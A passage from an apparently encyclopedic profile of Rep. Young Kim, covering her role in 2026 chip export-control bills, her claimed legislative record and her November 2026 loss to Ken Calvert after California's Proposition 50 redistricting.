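Kim supported legislation on chips and asked questions about it, but she left the drafting to others and sponsored none of the main bills. The committee took up 22 measures on 22 April 2026, most of them on export controls, and none was hers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Michael Baumgartner of Washington, who entered Congress only in 2025, sponsored one.

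### The chip bills in December 2026

Three of the committee's bills were close to becoming law in early December. Lawmakers had been trying since July to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The table gives the terms that *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December.

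| Bill | House sponsor | Committee vote, 2026 | Terms in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast | 42–2 | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga | 42–0 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Baumgartner | 36–8 | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment; 150 days for allies to align their controls |

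The MATCH Act would address Kim's second question to Kessler by giving Japan and the Netherlands a deadline. Negotiators softened the bill. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let them do so with American permission. The AI OVERWATCH Act had changed too. In January Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's ranking member, had said it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years.

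A scandal at Nvidia helped build support for the bills. In November the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down briefly after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 1 December two of Kim's committees, Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on China, interviewed Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

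That same day Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, but they had not yet released the final text. A year earlier the White House and Nvidia had gotten a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, dropped from the defense bill after the Senate passed it.

### "Nearly 40 bills"

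The *Biography* from Rep. Young Kim's office credits her with getting nearly 40 bills through the House and more than a dozen signed into law. It does not list the bills or explain how her office counted them.

The strictest count would include only bills she introduced as chief sponsor that became law under their own numbers. More than a dozen of those would be extremely unusual, since the Congress of 2023–2024 enacted 274 laws, about one for every two members. Her office is almost certainly using one of several looser methods.

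A count of Kim's laws can include bills that she helped lead but that became law under someone else's name. In her first term, Kim and Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, led a House bill on restoring Taiwan's observer status at the World Health Organization. President Biden signed the Senate's version in 2022, much as Lugar's bill on Radio Free Asia had become law instead of Royce's. The count can also include provisions that Congress folded into a larger law, such as the defense bill. Members of both parties count such provisions, which is fair when the text is substantially theirs, but Congress's records will not show the original bill as enacted.

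The House total is easier to believe. In a few months of 2025 her office announced the passage of five bills: the ARMOR Act, the Uyghur Policy Act, the PARTNER Act on relations in the Indo-Pacific, a small-business bill, and one to give several communities, including North Tustin in Orange County, their own zip codes. At that rate a member could reach 40 in six years, especially if a bill that passes in two Congresses counts twice, as the Uyghur Policy Act might. But the five bills vary widely in importance. Most bills that the House passes are uncontroversial, and leaders bring them up under the same fast procedure that the House used for Radio Free Asia in 2010.

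Both figures are plausible counts of the legislation Kim helped to lead, but they do not measure how much of it was her own work or how much effect it had.

The ARMOR Act, the Uyghur Policy Act, the Community Bank LIFT Act and the Partner with Korea Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, on their own or as part of a larger bill. Kim reintroduced the Uyghur Policy Act after an earlier version died in the Senate. She will not be in the House to do so again, so Bera or another member would have to introduce it as a new bill.

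## New district lines and the 2026 loss to Ken Calvert

Kim ran for Congress under three different maps in eight years. In 2020 she won the old 39th district even though Biden carried it. In 2021 California's redistricting commission redrew the state's districts using the new census, and that December Kim announced that she would run in the 40th, which covered much of inland Orange County and small parts of San Bernardino and Riverside counties.

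The new lines made it easier for Kim to beat a Democrat but left her more vulnerable to another Republican. In the June 2022 top-two primary, the Democrat, Asif Mahmood, came first. Kim beat Greg Raths, a Republican and retired Marine colonel, for second place by 34.7% to 23.2%. Raths took 40% of the votes cast for the two of them, a large share against a sitting member of Congress. This may be partly because much of the district was new to Kim.

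She then beat Mahmood in November with 56.8% of the vote. In 2024 she defeated another Democrat, Joe Kerr, with 55.3%, according to NBC News' *California House District 40 General Election Results 2024* (2024). Orange County voters cast 92% of the votes in that race and Riverside County voters 1%.

### Proposition 50

In the summer of 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts, five years before the next census. Trump had called on the party to create as many conservative seats as possible before the 2026 midterm elections. Governor Gavin Newsom and California's Democrats responded with Proposition 50, whose map was meant to win their party five more House seats. Supporters argued that California had to offset the Texas changes, according to *Calvert Ahead of Kim in Early Returns for Reconfigured Congressional District* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA.

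The state constitution assigned redistricting to the independent commission, so Democrats needed voters to amend it. Republicans objected that politicians were taking back a power that Californians had deliberately removed from them. They also unsuccessfully challenged the map in court, and the US Supreme Court refused to hear their appeal. According to Newsday's *Rep. Young Kim will face fellow Republican Ken Calvert* (2026), Kevin Kiley, whose Northern California district the Democrats broke up, left the Republican Party and became a vocal opponent of partisan redistricting. He ran as an independent in November and lost.

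A party that draws a map to gain seats usually concedes a few districts, crowding the other side's supporters into them and spreading its own voters across the rest. Democrats conceded the new 40th. They filled it with conservative voters from neighboring Republican seats, according to the Washington Examiner's *California GOP incumbents go to war in Trump loyalty test* (2026). Republicans led in voter registration there by almost nine points. The Cook Political Report's *California CA-40 House 2026* rated the seat Solid Republican and put its partisan lean at R+6, meaning it votes about six points more Republican than the country as a whole.

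Many of those voters came from Calvert's 41st district, which the same map made solidly Democratic. Kim had announced in the summer of 2025 that she would run again in the 40th. NOTUS's *Two House Republicans Will Face Off for California's 40th District* reports that Calvert entered the race hours after Proposition 50 passed. He already represented 51% of the new district, according to Ballotpedia's *Two Republican incumbents drawn into the same congressional district to face off* (2026).

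Calvert, who turned 73 during the campaign, first won election to Congress in 1992 and chaired the House subcommittee that writes the defense budget. He and Kim had been friendly colleagues.

### Kim's record on Trump

The seat was safely Republican, so each candidate first had to win over Republican voters, most of whom liked Trump. But Kim had spent years showing voters outside the party that she was independent of him.

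On 6 January 2021, three days after she took office, Kim voted to certify Biden's victory, while Calvert voted to reject some of Biden's electoral votes. When the House impeached Trump a week later over the attack on the Capitol, Kim voted against it and said she favored censure, a formal reprimand that carries no penalty. On 4 February she was one of 11 Republicans who joined the Democrats in removing Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, from her committees over inflammatory political statements.

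Kim also cooperated with Democrats on legislation more than most Republicans did. The Lugar Center and Georgetown University's McCourt School ranked her 16th in the House for bipartisanship in the 2023–2024 Congress. The Korea Daily, a Korean American newspaper, cited the ranking in an October 2026 profile that endorsed her and understated her 2018 losing margin as 1.2 points instead of 3.1. The ranking measures how often members sponsor bills with the other party, not how they vote on the questions that divide the parties.

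Kim supported Trump on the biggest of those questions in his second term. In May 2025 she voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, his tax and spending law, which the House passed by one vote.

Calvert's campaign cited Kim's support for the censure resolution and called her a "Trump betrayer," according to WPXI's *In heavily Democratic California, 2 GOP House rivals grapple in nasty fight* (2026), an Associated Press story. "I'm just pointing out somebody's record," Calvert said. He also used her reputation for bipartisanship against her, though he did not cite the ranking, telling the New York Times that she belonged to "the more moderate group in the House."

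The attacks on Kim that WPXI and the Washington Examiner described did not mention her votes on certification or Greene. Defending Greene would have been awkward for a Trump loyalist, because she had fallen out with Trump and left Congress in January 2026. Kim could have answered the attacks by citing her vote for the tax law, but the advertisements in those reports mostly attacked Calvert.

### The primary campaign

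Kim called herself a "Trump Republican" and promised on her website to "stand with President Trump." In 2018, she had told the Associated Press that she was "a different kind of candidate." Calvert's advertisements used old clips of her criticizing the president, and one ad called her "Trump-traitor Young Kim" and "a liberal and a liar."

Another Calvert ad said she had "threatened" Trump and played a clip of her saying "I'll whip his butt." The line was a joke about dating, taken out of context from a 2020 event where, according to the Washington Examiner, she praised Trump's leadership but said she would not let her daughters date or marry someone like him.

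Kim's advertisements accused Calvert of "sabotaging President Trump's agenda" and of working in "lockstep with Nancy Pelosi," the former Democratic speaker. One revived a 1990s incident in which police found him in his car with a prostitute. Calvert admitted the encounter at the time and never faced charges. Kim's campaign also sent voters mail claiming that he had voted to make taxpayers fund "sex change operations for children." His campaign called the claim fiction.

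Kim made a more substantial argument about Calvert's 33 years in office, asking, "How many more decades does he need to get things done?" Calvert pointed to the federal money he had brought home, including funds for flood protection on the Santa Ana River.

Kim compared Calvert's record with her own. She told the Washington Examiner that the House had passed over 180 of her bills and that over 50 had become law. Those figures are far higher than those in her official biography and probably include bills she only cosponsored.

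Trump declined to endorse either candidate in the primary, NOTUS reported. Calvert said Trump had endorsed him twice, but both endorsements were in earlier elections. There is also no sign that Trump endorsed either of them before November. The Associated Press's report of the result describes their fight over loyalty to him but mentions no endorsement, which it would probably have included.

Kim's campaign raised and spent more than Calvert's. Through 13 May, hers had raised $8.2 million and spent $6.6 million, while his had raised $5.7 million and spent $3.6 million. But super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate, spent more than $5.5 million supporting Calvert, according to Kim's campaign. If that figure is right, spending on Calvert's side exceeded her campaign's by about $2.5 million, not counting any spending by outside groups that helped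 Kim.

### June: two counties, two results

Five Democrats and an independent also ran in the 2 June primary. The table uses the 12 June count from the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 40* (2026), with the Orange County votes calculated by subtraction.

| Candidates | Riverside County | Orange County | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert | 52,228 (39.7%) | 22,968 (27.3%) | 75,196 (34.9%) |
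| Kim | 22,058 (16.8%) | 22,434 (26.7%) | 44,492 (20.6%) |
| Five Democrats | 55,092 (41.9%) | 37,563 (44.7%) | 92,655 (43.0%) |

Riverside County cast 1% of the votes in Kim's 2024 race and 61% in her 2026 race. Calvert led her by 30,704 votes overall and by 30,170 in Riverside County.

Together, the Democrats won more votes than either Republican, but they split those votes among themselves. The top Democrat, Esther Kim Varet, finished 8,639 votes behind Kim. If two of the three leading Democrats had stayed out and their supporters had backed the third, Kim would have finished third and her campaign would have ended in June. The Associated Press did not confirm Kim's place in the general election until a week after the primary.

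### From June to November

The 43% of primary voters who had chosen a Democrat had no Democrat to vote for in November. Jon Fleischman, a Republican strategist, had asked in May where "all the Democrats and nonconservative voters" would end up if both Republicans advanced. Kim's campaign expected them to favor her. After the primary, it said she had attracted many crossover voters in every previous race, while Calvert had regularly run behind other Republicans.

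In the autumn Kim spoke more about the cost of gas, groceries and utilities. Calvert criticized her on China, where her subcommittee work gave her the most authority. A television advertisement said she "fell into Beijing's trap" by taking donations from a man whom the FBI later identified as a Chinese foreign agent, according to *Calvert Declares Victory in Bitter Congressional Contest* (2026), also from MyNewsLA. Kim had returned the money, but Calvert said she did so only because "she got caught."

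Calvert's campaign literature described the donor as "a registered foreign agent for Chinese state media." The law requires people who do certain kinds of work for foreign interests to register, and registration does not by itself suggest spying. The donations were embarrassing for the chair of a subcommittee that deals with China, but they are not evidence that Beijing influenced her work. Kim replied that Calvert had been caught up in a "bribery scheme" involving Chinese nationals and had himself returned campaign money in 2015.

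In September Calvert accused Kim of failing to disclose $100,000 that her husband had earned from a nonprofit. Kim accused him of steering public money to projects near his rental properties.

### The result

Calvert led 54% to 46% on election night, 3 November, and declared victory two days later. The Associated Press called the race for him at 9:31 p.m. Eastern time on 9 November. In that night's count, he had 98,455 votes to Kim's 85,145, or 53.6% to 46.4%. California does not have to certify the result until 11 December, so the final figures may differ slightly.

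Kim gained some ground in the late count. Calvert won only 51% of the roughly 33,000 votes that counties added after the California Secretary of State's update on the afternoon of 6 November. Late ballots in California usually lean Democratic, so this fits the idea that Kim did better with Democrats than with Republicans.

Kim conceded on the evening of the 9th. In 2018 she had accused her opponent's side of tampering with ballots, but this time she congratulated the winner and did not question the count. She blamed Newsom's "political redistricting scheme," which she said had forced two Republican members of Congress into the same race, according to MyNewsLA's *Kim Acknowledges Loss to Calvert in Congressional Race* (2026).

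### Was it the map?

Kim was right that Proposition 50 caused the contest. Without it, Calvert would have had little reason to leave the 41st district, and Kim would have run in a seat she had won by more than 10 points in 2024. She might still have lost that seat in 2026, a very good year for Democrats, but most Republicans would have supported her.

The map also gave Calvert an advantage. Most of the district's voters lived in Riverside County, where he had spent his life and few people had ever had the chance to vote for Kim. In June, he won 70% of the votes cast there for either of them.

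Kim also finished 534 votes behind Calvert in Orange County, although her constituents had been concentrated there since 2023 and her campaign had outspent his. Redistricting does not easily explain why Republicans in her own county split almost evenly between her and a congressman from the next one. Some of her usual supporters were Democrats who had their own candidates in June, which would have lowered her total. Calvert's attacks on her loyalty probably mattered too, and Raths's 40% in 2022 suggests that many local Republicans were open to an alternative before Proposition 50.

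Kim could still overcome this in November, because Democrats and independents could no longer vote for their own candidates. If the same people had voted as in June, and Kim and Calvert had each kept their June voters, she would have needed about 66% of the remaining voters to win, and her final share of 46.4% implies that she got about 58%. The November electorate was certainly different, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that she won most of those voters, though far fewer than she needed.

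Her spring campaign had made it harder to win Democratic votes. Democrats who remembered her criticism of Trump had since heard her promise to stand with him and attack Calvert for siding with Pelosi. She needed Republican votes in the primary, so she could hardly have ignored Trump. Calvert didn't have this conflict, because he could run as the more loyal Republican in both rounds and needed only a minority of the other voters.

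The new map meant that one of the two had to lose, and it explains much of why Kim did. Her weakness among Orange County Republicans, and her failure to win enough Democrats to make up for it, explain much of the rest.

### The chair and Seoul's Republican contacts

Kim would have lost the subcommittee chair even if she had won, because Democrats took the House in the same election. At most, she could have become ranking member, the post Bera holds now. Calvert will lose his subcommittee chair for the same reason.

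A fourth term would have made her the longest-serving Korean American in the House, according to The Korea Daily. Her defeat leaves four Korean Americans in the next Congress, all Democrats: Senator Andy Kim and Representatives Marilyn Strickland, Dave Min and Dan Koh, who won a Massachusetts seat in November.

Korean American leaders were worried about this while Kim was trailing, before she conceded. Kim Dong-suk, of the advocacy group Korean American Grassroots Conference, gave the most specific account of what Seoul would lose. He told the Korea Times that after South Korean President Lee Jae Myung took office in 2025, Young Kim introduced him to Republicans in Congress. She also arranged site visits when South Korean companies invested in Republican districts, he said. His comments appear in *More Korean Americans in Congress, fewer Republican allies* (Park, 2026).

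Sunny Park, a retired businessman who leads the American Korean Friendship Society, called Kim's defeat a loss for Korean Americans and for the country. Park, a Republican since 1979, expects most future Korean American members of Congress to be Democrats and considers that a risk. He said Asian Americans "cannot afford to be labeled uniformly Democratic and liberal."

Both men admired Kim, and neither claimed that she was Seoul's only route to Republicans. South Korea can still approach the White House and other members directly, and Republicans with South Korean-owned factories in their districts have their own reasons to listen. Republican contacts in Congress will also matter less for passing legislation while Democrats control it. But Trump remains president until January 2029, and South Korea will have no Korean American Republican in Congress to help make its case to his party. Kim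 Dong-suk advised Seoul to look beyond the White House, to Congress as a whole and to the places where Korean Americans live.
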